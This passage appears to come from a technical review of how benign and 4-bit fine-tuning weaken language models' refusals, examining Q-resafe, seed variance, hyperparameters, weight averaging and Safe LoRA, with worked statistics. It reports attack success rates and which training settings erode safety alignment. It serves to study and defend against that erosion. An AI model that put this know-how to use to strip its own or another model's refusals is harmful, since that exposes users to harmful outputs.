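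For the training itself they use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for learning from pairs of answers. For a prompt x with preferred answer y₁ and rejected answer y₂, the loss is

L = −log σ( β × [ log p(y₁|x)/p₀(y₁|x) − log p(y₂|x)/p₀(y₂|x) ] )

p is the probability the model now gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before the repair, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 2 + log 2 = 1.386. With β at 0.01, the value in the appendix, the loss falls only to 0.686. It reaches 0.313 when the bracket reaches 100, which is possible for answers several hundred tokens long because their log-probabilities are sums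 over all the tokens. A small β lets the model move a long way from its starting point before the loss levels off.

The importance score in the second step comes from an older method for pruning networks, SNIP:

importance = | weight × gradient of the loss for that weight |

This score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01 and ranks above a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 0.1, which scores 0.005. Chen and colleagues average the scores over a calibration set and recompute them every 1,000 steps, because the set of important weights changes during training.

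The resulting mask covers individual entries of the weight matrix, but each number in the adapter's two matrices affects a whole row or column of their product. Masking the adapter's entries therefore cannot restrict the update to exactly the marked weights. The paper's main equation applies the mask to the product, while its algorithm applies separate masks to the two matrices, which is not equivalent.

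With benign data, the repaired 4-bit Llama-2 had an attack success rate of 1.8%, close to the original 0.3%. The rate was higher with harmful data, at 13.6% after identity shifting and 14.1% with 100 directly harmful examples. Both figures were far below the unrepaired models' rates but more than forty times the original rate.

### What the mask contributes

Chen and colleagues present the mask as a way to restore safety while leaving most of the model alone. Their ablation on the 4-bit Llama-2 varies τ, the share of weights that the repair may change:

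| Share of weights updated | Attack success rate | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 0% | 42.2% | none given | 6.4 |

The model was safest and had the highest quality score with no mask. The default setting updates 60% of the weights, which is hard to describe as a small critical portion. Chen and colleagues attribute the jump to 42.2% in the last row to not identifying important weights, but that row updates 0% of the weights, so no repair takes place. To show that the scores identify the right weights, they would have needed to compare the default with a run that updated a random 60%.

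A comparison with ordinary training methods supports the same conclusion, this time using Alpaca prompts and two passes over the data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) here means training on the good answers alone.

| Repair | Attack success rate, QLoRA model | Attack success rate, LLM-QAT model | GPU hours, QLoRA model | GPU hours, LLM-QAT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.9% | 12.4% | 3.4 | 8.4 |
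| DPO | 2.4% | 1.5% | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| Q-resafe | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Ordinary DPO on the QLoRA model reached the same 2.4% as Q-resafe, so the large improvement over SFT comes from training on preference pairs. The mask cuts the run from 3.8 GPU hours to 1.2. That is a modest saving for a team that repairs one small model now and then, and standard training libraries already support DPO.

### Trying the repair on one GPU

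The Q-resafe preprint gives the LoRA rank as 2048 in the experiments section and 128 in the appendix, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose between them. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, a rank-2048 adapter has 2 × 2048 × 4096 entries, exactly as many as the matrix itself, so training it takes as much memory as full fine-tuning. A rank-128 adapter needs a sixteenth of that. Only the lower rank makes sense on one consumer GPU. The team used four A100 cards with 40 GB each.

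Other figures disagree too. For models trained on directly harmful data, the text gives 83.7% for Llama-2 with LLM-QAT and 67.3% for Gemma with AQLM, while the table gives 71.2% and 55.4%. AWQ on Llama-2 at 4 bits appears as 42.4% in one table and 17.4% in another. The text also gives 7.3 points as the most that AWQ raised Llama-2's rate under altered sampling. That holds at temperature 0.95, but the table shows a rise of 17.3 points at top-p 0.7. The listed file sizes cannot all be right. The 16-bit Gemma is 17.1 GB, so a version with every weight in 4 bits needs at least 4.3 GB, yet the appendix lists 2.8 GB for both it and the smaller Llama-2. These discrepancies don't overturn the large effects, such as the fall from 42% to about 2% after DPO, but they are a good reason not to rely on differences of a few points.

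*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) criticises Q-resafe for needing extra curated data and a mixture of precisions, which sacrifices some of the efficiency that quantisation was meant to provide. The objection about data seems a little harsh, since the labels are automatic and only the prompts need choosing. The objection about precision is stronger, particularly for the version of Q-resafe that works with AWQ, which does no DPO training, keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and quantises the rest to 4. If it keeps the default share of 60% at 16 bits, the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, and a 7-billion-parameter model takes 9.8 GB instead of the 3.5 GB it would take at 4 bits throughout.

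DPO may also work less reliably on other models. Zhang and colleagues used it to repair models they had deliberately made unsafe, and on the whole it was the most effective of their six methods, though it reduced accuracy somewhat. Their results for Llama-3.1 were much more uneven. DPO lowered the unsafety score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.76 when the damage came from AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant. The score did not improve when the damage came from LoRA or QLoRA (changes of 0.00 and +0.02), whereas repairing those models with plain LoRA on safe answers lowered it by 0.31 and 0.26. A team that tries DPO on a QLoRA model should therefore rerun the full refusal test afterwards and keep supervised training on refusals as a fallback.

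## One 4-bit fine-tuning run repeated with five seeds

Most of the Q-resafe figures appear to come from one training run each. Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada, measured how much such figures can vary between runs. They fine-tuned the same 4-bit models on the same harmless data five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, one recipe produced a model that fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and a model that fulfilled 82% with another.

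The set-up resembles that of a small team. The group loaded Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.3 in 4 bits and trained LoRA adapters with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00002. The training data were Dolly and a random subset of Alpaca, each with 14,624 question-answer pairs. Neither contained safety-related questions. Each run made five passes over the data, of about 229 steps each, and the group saved a checkpoint after every pass.

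A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. In LoRA training, it sets the order of the examples and the random starting values in the adapter's A matrix. Neither has anything to do with safety, so any effect they have on the score is noise to a team.

The group sent each model the 440 SORRY-Bench requests at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token, and again at 0.7. The benchmark's judge model, also loaded in 4 bits, labelled the answers.

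### Pretrained or instruction-tuned models

The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the pretrained versions and omits the "Instruct" label that both companies put in the names of their chat models. The card for Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* mentions training for helpfulness and safety only for the tuned versions. In the demonstration in Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3*, the model only continues text, turning "This is a test" into an emergency broadcast announcement. According to the same card, even the Instruct version has no moderation mechanisms.

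The group probably used the models it linked to, and if so, those models had little safety alignment to lose. A pretrained model often responds to a harmful request with more text of the same kind instead of an answer, and a judge would usually count that as non-compliance. Training on thousands of helpful answers teaches the model to answer questions, including harmful ones. This raises the harmfulness score, just as removing a habit of refusing would.

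The study is therefore better evidence of how much safety scores vary than of how much alignment benign fine-tuning removes. Even so, a team that fine-tunes a pretrained model on Dolly can expect it to comply with most harmful requests.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a later study by part of the same group, explicitly starts from instruction-tuned models. The 1B Llama chat model gave harmful answers to 9.4% of 1,840 unsafe prompts before training, and to between about 11% and 17% after training on one of four maths, science or reading datasets. Another model, Qwen-3-4B, fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on maths problems. These rates are far below 73%, but the data, judge and precision all differ from the 2025 study, so we can't tell from them which version of Llama that study used.

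### Training on the model's own answers

Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the rise in harmfulness comes from the content of the data or from 4-bit LoRA training itself. They kept the Dolly and Alpaca questions but replaced the original answers with ones generated by Llama-3.2-1B. They then did five new runs per dataset, training the same model on these answers with the same quantisation and LoRA set-up.

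Harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers. On the Dolly questions, it fell after one pass and ended slightly above the starting model's score. The group concluded that new content causes most of the damage. The result rules out the simplest mechanical explanation, that loading a model in 4 bits and running an optimiser on an adapter is enough to produce the full effect.

It is a weaker test of the mechanics than it looks, though, because a model has little to learn from its own answers. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and let ∇ be the gradient with respect to the weights. Averaged over the model's own answers, the training gradient is

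Σ p(y|x) ∇ log p(y|x) = Σ ∇ p(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The sums run over all possible answers, whose probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of the total is zero. If the training answers are sampled at temperature 1, the expected gradient is therefore zero at the start of training. The weights still change because five passes over a finite set of answers let the model memorise them, which would fit the slight rise at the end. But the weights probably change much less than in training on the original answers.

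The experiment thus changes both the content of the answers and the size of the update. A run on the original answers, stopped when its update was equally small, would help separate their effects. There was also no 16-bit run, so the experiment can't show whether new content does more damage to a 4-bit base than to a 16-bit one. And if the model was the pretrained version, training on its own answers would have done little to teach it to answer questions, so one would expect a small rise.

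In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that content matters. They trained eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, with identical LoRA settings and three seeds for each combination. On seven of the models, Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 points in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and the programming dataset Code-Alpaca in 15. Mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA) mostly changed compliance by no more than a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points.

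The models did not write the GSM8K or MedQA answers either, so training on answers from an outside source isn't enough to weaken refusal. The kind of task seems to matter. GSM8K may also change chat models less because they have already seen so much similar mathematics.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning makes a model forget which requests are harmful. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal values as input, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe still separated the two almost perfectly, even in a Ministral-8B model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, its readings for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones. The near-perfect separation is evidence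 against forgetting, the first of the two explanations that Qi and colleagues offered, although it can't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

### Three sources of spread

Repeated sampling changes the score even when the model stays the same. At temperature 0.7 the software draws each token at random, so a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Fraser and colleagues print two answers that the same fine-tuned Llama model gave to a request for insults aimed at Chinese and Asian students. One criticises the user as xenophobic, and the other calls the students an enemy and a threat. Across five runs of the whole benchmark on the same model, scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original models.

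Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this on four unmodified chat models with 876 harmful prompts. The table gives the share of prompts whose label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) changed at least once over five samples at the same temperature.

| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
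| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

The changes at temperature 0 come from small numerical differences on the GPU and from the judge labelling similar answers inconsistently.

The training seed is a separate source of randomness. Temperature 0 largely isolates its effect because the software no longer draws tokens at random, and Fraser and colleagues still found differences between seeds at that setting. At temperature 0.7, both kinds of randomness contribute to the results. The gap between 0.73 and 0.82 appeared at this temperature, for Llama after four passes over Dolly.

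Temperature can also shift the average. The fine-tuned Llama models had a higher average score at 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral showed no clear difference. The ranges for the five Llama seeds overlapped so much that a team with one run could have found the opposite. By contrast, Larsen found that full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, perhaps because the answers became less coherent. A team should therefore test at the temperature it will use in deployment and report that temperature with the score.

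### How much of the gap is chance

With 440 prompts, some spread is unavoidable. If a model's true rate is p, the standard error of its measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/440). Halfway between the two extreme scores, at p = 0.775, this gives

√(0.775 × 0.225 / 440) = 0.020

or 2 points. The highest and lowest of five such measurements differ by 2.33 standard errors on average, or 4.6 points. The observed gap of 9 points, about 40 prompts out of 440, is twice that.

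Chance would produce a gap this wide in about one in 80 sets of five. But the group measured 40 sets (four combinations of model and dataset, five checkpoints and two temperatures), and this gap was the widest, so on this calculation alone, chance could plausibly explain it.

However, the calculation overstates the role of chance because it treats each model as if it had answered a fresh set of requests. All five models answered the same 440 requests, so differences in how easy the requests are to refuse don't add to the variation between models. The only remaining chance variation comes from the random sampling of tokens.

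Larsen's figures give a rough upper limit on the sampling noise. A prompt with an even chance of compliance has a variance of 0.25 and gets mixed labels in 94% of sets of five samples. If 20% of prompts get mixed labels, about the highest rate in the table at temperature 0.7, the average variance per prompt is at most 0.20 / 0.94 × 0.25 = 0.053. The standard error over 440 prompts is then at most √(0.053/440), or 1.1 points, and sampling noise alone would produce an expected gap of at most 2.6 points between the highest and lowest of five runs. Fine-tuned models may get mixed labels more often than these chat models did, but even a rate of 40% would raise the expected gap to only 3.6 points. Most of the 9 points therefore probably reflects real differences between models trained with the same recipe.

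### Later studies that report seeds

The runs by Cao and colleagues give the best measure so far of how much the seed matters for chat models. They tested 288 harmful requests at temperature 0. Compliance differed between the highest and lowest of the three seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds raised compliance by at least 10 points and others did not, so a single run could have fallen on either side of that threshold. The median includes the datasets that barely affected refusal, so the typical spread is probably wider where refusal does weaken. Cao and colleagues don't mention quantisation, so nobody has yet shown whether a 4-bit base widens the spread.

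*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) varied the seed at an earlier stage, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse. Among 150 models with a billion parameters each, this seed accounted for 19% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a refusal, and the pretraining data and the pretraining run accounted for the rest. Yet two models that differed only in this seed failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. If benign fine-tuning behaves similarly, comparing two models prompt by prompt will remove much of the noise.

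Fixing the seed does not remove the need to repeat the run. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and the three models agreed with one another barely more than models from different seeds did, because small numerical differences between GPU runs had grown during training. These differences have much less time to grow in a short LoRA run, but fixing the seed still hides the variation between seeds instead of reducing it.

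The scores also varied widely between seeds when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca through OpenAI's hosted service, although the average was lower than before fine-tuning. OpenAI's log recorded a safety check on each new model, and the company may apply other safeguards, so the lower average is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning itself.

### How many prompts and runs a team needs

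Whether a team needs to repeat training with several seeds depends on what it wants to claim. A team that has trained one model and plans to serve it needs to know whether that checkpoint is less safe than the original model. Variation between seeds doesn't matter here, because users will only get that checkpoint. A team that wants to claim one recipe is safer than another, such as fine-tuning with a protective method rather than without it, has to repeat the training with several seeds.

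For the single checkpoint, suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level. The change must then be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, and 2.8² = 7.84. If the team compares only the overall rates, and both are near 50%, the number of prompts is

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.25) / d²

where d is the change. This gives 392 prompts for a 10-point change and 1,568 for a 5-point change. With 440 prompts, the smallest change the team can reliably detect is about 9 points.

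Comparing the two models prompt by prompt is much more efficient. Let b be the share of prompts that go from refusal to compliance and c the share that go the other way, so that d = b − c. Then

n = 7.84 × (b + c − d²) / d²

If 10% of prompts become compliant and 5% become refusals, the net change is 5 points and the team needs 7.84 × 0.1475 / 0.0025, or about 460 prompts. If the shares are 15% and 5%, the net change is 10 points and about 150 prompts are enough. The 440 prompts in SORRY-Bench are just about enough to detect a 5-point change, provided the team keeps each answer's label as well as the totals. If more labels changed in both directions but the net change stayed the same, the team would need more prompts.

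For a comparison of recipes, the key quantity is s, the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe. Three runs typically span about 1.6 standard deviations, so the median gap of 5 points in the chat models implies an s of about 3 points. The widest gap among the 4-bit Llama runs, 9 points over five runs, implies about 4. The number of runs for each recipe is roughly

k = 2 × 7.84 × s² / d²

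With s = 3 and d = 5, this comes to 5.6. The usual small-sample correction raises it to 7, because the team has to estimate s from the same few runs.

| Claim | 10-point change | 5-point change |
|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint is less safe (same prompts, compared one by one) | 150 prompts | 460 prompts |
| This checkpoint is less safe (overall rates only, near 50%) | 390 prompts | 1,570 prompts |
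| This recipe is less safe, s = 3 points | 3 runs per recipe | 7 runs per recipe |
| This recipe is less safe, s = 4 points | 4 runs per recipe | 12 runs per recipe |

A reasonable rule for a small team is to use at least 440 prompts and three or four runs per recipe, and to make no claim about differences of 5 points or less between recipes. The team should also report every run's score, the temperature and the judge. With the five seeds that Fraser and colleagues used, a team can reliably detect differences of about 6 to 8 points. A team that can do only one run can still report the result for that checkpoint, but it can't attribute a small improvement to the recipe.

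Sampling several answers to each prompt is less useful for estimating the overall rate than adding new prompts. For the same amount of computing, new prompts reduce the error from both the randomness in the answers and the limited list of prompts. Larsen recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, which makes sense for deciding whether a model refuses one particular request.

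Adding more prompts from one benchmark won't cover the kinds of request that benchmark leaves out. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, after training on GSM8K, looked clearly safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of requests chosen for their openly harmful intent. A team should test its model on a second set of prompts from a different source before concluding that fine-tuning left its refusals intact.

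## Whether ordinary training settings decide safety

A team can choose its learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data, though it can't sensibly choose its seed. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that poor choices of these settings often cause the safety loss that earlier studies attributed to benign fine-tuning itself. Better settings cut the share of unsafe answers from a fine-tuned Llama-2 from 16% to about 5%. There is good evidence that settings matter, but much weaker evidence that the right settings are enough to preserve safety, especially for a 4-bit base, which the study did not cover.

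### The fall from 16% to 5%

Kim and colleagues updated every weight, starting with settings from Qi and colleagues: a learning rate of 0.00002 and eight examples at a time on each of two GPUs. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of passes and gradient accumulation (explained below), and ran similar sweeps on Llama-3.2-1B. For their main safety test, they sent each model the 520 AdvBench requests and counted an answer as unsafe if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals.

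| Model and training data | Default settings | Best settings found | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 18.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Phi-3-3B, Dolly | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |

In the first row, the number of unsafe answers fell from 83 to 24, a much larger drop than sampling error would produce. The MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 4.46 to 4.89, so the safer model was no worse at ordinary conversation.

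However, the keyword rule's list includes "illegal", "unethical" and even "Hello!", so an answer that calls car theft illegal and then explains how to do it counts as safe. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the best settings lowered Llama-2's rate of unsafe answers only from 57.5% to 48.9%. Kim and colleagues also appear to have picked the best settings using the same requests they used to report the result, which would make those settings look safer than they are. They don't say which settings these were.

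The starting figure could also be mistaken for the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues reported for Alpaca, which came from a different test. On AdvBench, their Alpaca model scored 5.2%, while the comparable figures from Kim and colleagues are 18.5% before tuning the settings and 8.1% after. If the two keyword rules are similar, the tuned model was no safer than the Alpaca model that first prompted concern.

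The choice of data mattered at least as much as the settings. After training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another collection of instructions and answers, Llama-2 gave no unsafe answers, and after 50,000 it gave one.

### How far the weights move

Kim and colleagues explain their results by how far fine-tuning moved the weights from their original values. They found that models whose weights had moved further tended to have higher attack success rates. On this account, the original model sits in a "safety basin", a region of weight values where it still refuses harmful requests, and large or numerous updates push it out of that region.

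The settings control that distance in a simple way. Adam changes each weight by

change = −η × m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square and ε is a tiny constant. Dividing by √v cancels the gradient's overall size, so one update seldom moves a weight by much more than η. The total movement is therefore at most about η times the number of updates, and the number of updates in one pass is the number of examples divided by the batch size. For the 14,400 examples in Dolly, ignoring any change in the learning rate during training:

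| Batch size | Learning rate | Updates per pass | Most a weight can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.00005 | 900 | 0.045 |
| 16 | 0.00002 | 900 | 0.018 |
| 64 | 0.00002 | 225 | 0.0045 |
| 256 | 0.00002 | 56 | 0.0011 |

The weights' net movement is smaller than the summed size of the updates because successive updates partly cancel. Larger batches average out more of the noise in the gradient, which Kim and colleagues describe as more stable training, but they also mean fewer updates per pass through the data. Kim and colleagues added passes to compensate, but five passes at a batch size of 256 still come to only about 280 updates. Comparing batch sizes at equal numbers of updates would show whether stability affects safety beyond limiting how far the weights move.

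How far the weights move may not be the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues also penalised large weight changes, but this barely helped. The rate fell from 16.0% to 14.4% on Dolly and stayed at 18.5% on Alpaca. The penalty may have been too weak, or the direction in which the weights move may matter more than the distance.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the direction of weight changes matters for safety. They trained a model on harmful answers to find a "danger" direction in the weights, then measured how far Qwen3-8B moved along it while learning from 5,000 Dolly examples. The model moved quickly at first, but its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 even though the movement had slowed. This fits a basin with a fairly sharp edge, so a small drop in safety early in training is a poor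 predictor of later safety.

### Small GPUs and gradient accumulation

A single GPU may have enough memory for only one or two training examples at a time. Gradient accumulation gets around this limit by processing several small batches in turn and adding up their gradients before updating the weights. *CSULoRA* (2026), a study of safer adapters, used a batch size of 1 with 16 accumulation steps, for an effective batch size of 16.

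One pass over the data takes about as much computation with gradient accumulation as without it, although a larger GPU would finish sooner by processing the examples together. Training takes longer mainly because each pass makes fewer updates. With an effective batch size of 320, Dolly provides 45 updates per pass, so reaching the 900 updates of the default run takes 20 passes. Kim and colleagues report 45 minutes per pass on two GPUs, so 20 passes would take 15 hours.

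Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, advise against gradient accumulation on a single GPU. They found that training is stable even with a batch size of 1 if β₂ is adjusted. This setting controls how slowly Adam's average of squared gradients forgets old values. The new β₂ is the old β₂ raised to the power of the new batch size divided by the old one. For example, reducing the batch size from 16 to 1 changes β₂ from 0.999 to 0.999^(1/16), or about 0.99994.

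This advice seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but Marek and colleagues compared settings by validation loss, the model's prediction error on text held out from training, and never tested refusals. The two could be compatible, because a batch size of 1 means 16 times as many updates as a batch size of 16, and a learning rate 16 times lower would keep the same upper limit on how far the weights can move. Until someone tests refusals with those settings, gradient accumulation is the more cautious choice for a small team. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) reports that the best batch size for LoRA depends on the amount of data but hardly on the rank or the model size, so a team can save time by searching for it with a small model. That result concerns task performance, so the refusal test still has to use the real model.

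### Averaging the weights

The lowest rates in the first table come from an exponential moving average (EMA), a running average of the weights during training. After each update, the software computes

new average = ρ × old average + (1 − ρ) × current weights

where ρ is the share of the old average that it keeps. The average starts at the original weights. Suppose one weight starts at 0.500 and training raises it by 0.010 at each update:

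| Update | Current weight | Average, ρ = 0.25 | Average, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 0.510 | 0.5075 | 0.5010 |
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.5169 | 0.5029 |
| 3 | 0.530 | 0.5267 | 0.5056 |

With ρ = 0.25, the first average is 0.25 × 0.500 + 0.75 × 0.510 = 0.5075. By the third update, the original weight contributes 0.25³, or 1.6%, of the average, which trails the current weight by a third of one update.

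Such a small lag can't plausibly explain the results. Kim and colleagues used ρ = 0.25 for the 2.7% result, according to their ablation, though the main text gives 0.1. At 0.25, the average trails the current weights by a third of an update. Over 900 updates, that makes it practically the same model as the current weights, which scored 16.0%. Even ρ = 0.01, where the average is 99% current weights, supposedly lowered the rate to 10.2%. The code may do something other than the printed rule, such as pulling the weights back towards the original model during training. A team that implements the printed rule shouldn't expect the published benefit.

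A larger ρ keeps the model nearer its starting point. At ρ = 0.999, the original weights still make up 41% of the average after 900 updates. The average then needs 32-bit storage, because each update changes it too little for 16 bits to record. For a full 7-billion-parameter model, that takes 28 GB, more than a 24 GB card can hold. A rank-16 adapter on all the main weight matrices of Llama-2-7B has about 40 million parameters, so its average takes only 160 MB.

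Kim and colleagues found that mixing the original weights back into the finished model lowered its attack success rate. With LoRA, an equal mix of the original and fine-tuned weights is the same as halving the constant that multiplies BA. A team can do this after training without storing an average, but it has to recheck task accuracy because this halves the adapter's entire change to the weights.

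### One hundred harmless examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report results that seem to conflict with the idea that benign fine-tuning is mostly safe. When they trained every weight of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca examples, its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Even a Llama model that had first received extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals went from 0% to 59.6%.

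| | Kim and colleagues, default run | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Data | 14,400 Dolly examples | 100 Alpaca examples, five passes |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |
| Batch size | 16 | 20 |
| Updates | 900 per pass | 25 |
| Requests | AdvBench | HEx-PHI, the set by Qi and colleagues |
| Judge | Keyword rule | GPT-4o mini |
| Attack success rate | 16.0% | 75.4% |

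In 25 updates at a learning rate of 0.00005, no weight can move much more than 0.00125. The limit is about the same for one pass over Dolly at a batch size of 256, so it doesn't explain why this model lost so much more of its safety.

The learning rate probably explains part of it. It is the highest that Kim and colleagues tried on Llama-2, and they found that at this rate the model became unsafe early and stayed unsafe however long training continued. Guo and colleagues' accuracy results also suggest that the training was too aggressive. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 55.0 after 100 examples and to 28.0 after 5,000, close to the 25 expected from guessing. A team that checked accuracy would have rejected that model. Qwen is harder to explain with Kim and colleagues' argument, because after 100 examples it had lost most of its refusals but fewer than five MMLU points.

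The tests also differ, and the Alpaca model that Qi and colleagues trained scored about three times worse on HEx-PHI than on AdvBench. Guo and colleagues did not vary the learning rate in full fine-tuning. Repeating their 100-example run at a learning rate of 0.00001 and evaluating the result on both tests would settle much of the disagreement.

Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupts the last layers, which turn that recognition into a refusal. In one experiment, they copied the final layer's output at the start of an answer from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because the model computes its first word directly from that output, so copying it should restore nearly all of the preference wherever the damage lies.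 Better evidence is that, after the 100-example runs, further training on only ten safety examples brought the rate of compliance with harmful requests back to 0%, although they did not report whether the repaired models also refused harmless requests.

### Adapters and 4-bit bases

Both groups found LoRA safer than full fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues found that Llama-2 with LoRA scored 3.7% on AdvBench after training on Dolly. Guo and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 with LoRA scored 2.4% after 100 examples, but 44.8% after 5,000. The 100-example run made only about 20 updates and left MMLU almost unchanged, so the adapter may have learned very little. The 5,000-example run is closer to what a small team would do, and it lowered MMLU by only about three points. Qwen reached just 9.1% with the same recipe, so results for one model don't reliably predict results for another.

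Neither paper mentions a quantised base. The Q-resafe study suggests that gentle settings may not be enough to keep a quantised model safe. Its 4-bit QLoRA model lost much of its safety when trained on benign data at a very low learning rate, although the test prompt encouraged obedience and the run probably used far more data.

Fine-tuning probably has less room for error at 4 bits, because rounding has already altered the weights. Kim and colleagues added random noise to Llama-2's weights and found that refusals disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.004, while conversation quality declined slowly. In a block whose largest weight is 0.05, simple 4-bit rounding has a typical error of 0.05 / 7 / √12, or about 0.002, which is half that noise level before training begins. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligned but Fragile* that storing Llama-3-8B-Instruct's weights in 4 bits, with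 no fine-tuning, raised its attack success rate from 10.7% to 21.0% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests.

Liu and colleagues then tried to make refusal more tolerant of such errors. A hundred steps of ordinary safety training before quantisation lowered the 4-bit model's HarmBench rate to 9.0%. They followed this with zeroth-order optimisation, which shifts the weights slightly in random directions, measures how the loss changes and updates the weights accordingly. The HarmBench rate stayed at 9.0%, but the rates from two other judges fell by one and four points. Most of the gain therefore came from the safety training, and nobody has shown that the gain lasts through later benign fine-tuning.

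A team can test settings on its own 4-bit base, but choosing a run only because it gives the fewest unsafe answers will usually select a model that has learned nothing new. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing settings by accuracy on the task. In their LoRA runs on unquantised models, harmfulness generally rose in the first pass or two through the data and then fell while accuracy kept improving, so stopping early was not safer. Their models trained to answer with a single letter also did so when given harmful requests, and the judge labelled many of these replies unsafe.

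A team with one GPU can train at three learning rates, with an effective batch size of at least 16, and save the adapter after every pass through the data. The team discards any adapter that misses the accuracy target, runs the refusal test on the rest and reads a sample of the answers. It then tests the chosen adapter again on requests that were not used to select it.

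## Safe LoRA: correcting an adapter after training

Gentle settings limit the damage during training, but a team may already have an adapter that does its task well and has weakened the model's refusals. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed correcting such an adapter with matrix arithmetic, without further training or examples. Published results vary widely. The method cut the attack success rate on a quantised Llama 2 from 83.65% to 0.19% in one study, but in another study of the same model, unquantised, it lowered the average rate only from 37.34% to 30.46%.

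### How the method selects and corrects layers

The method starts from two versions of the same model, the pretrained base version and the safety-trained chat version. For each weight matrix that has an adapter, the software subtracts one from the other:

V = W(aligned) − W(unaligned)

Hsu and colleagues call V the alignment matrix. They assume that a weight change is fairly safe if it lies in the directions V covers, and suspect otherwise. But V includes everything that chat training changed, so it mixes refusal with ordinary instruction-following.

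The correction then takes three steps.

1. Build a projection matrix C from V and multiply the adapter's change, ΔW = BA, by it. The product CΔW keeps the part of the change that lies in V's directions.
2. Measure how similar the change is before and after projection.
3. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave that part of the adapter alone.

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

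similarity = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ × ‖CΔW‖)

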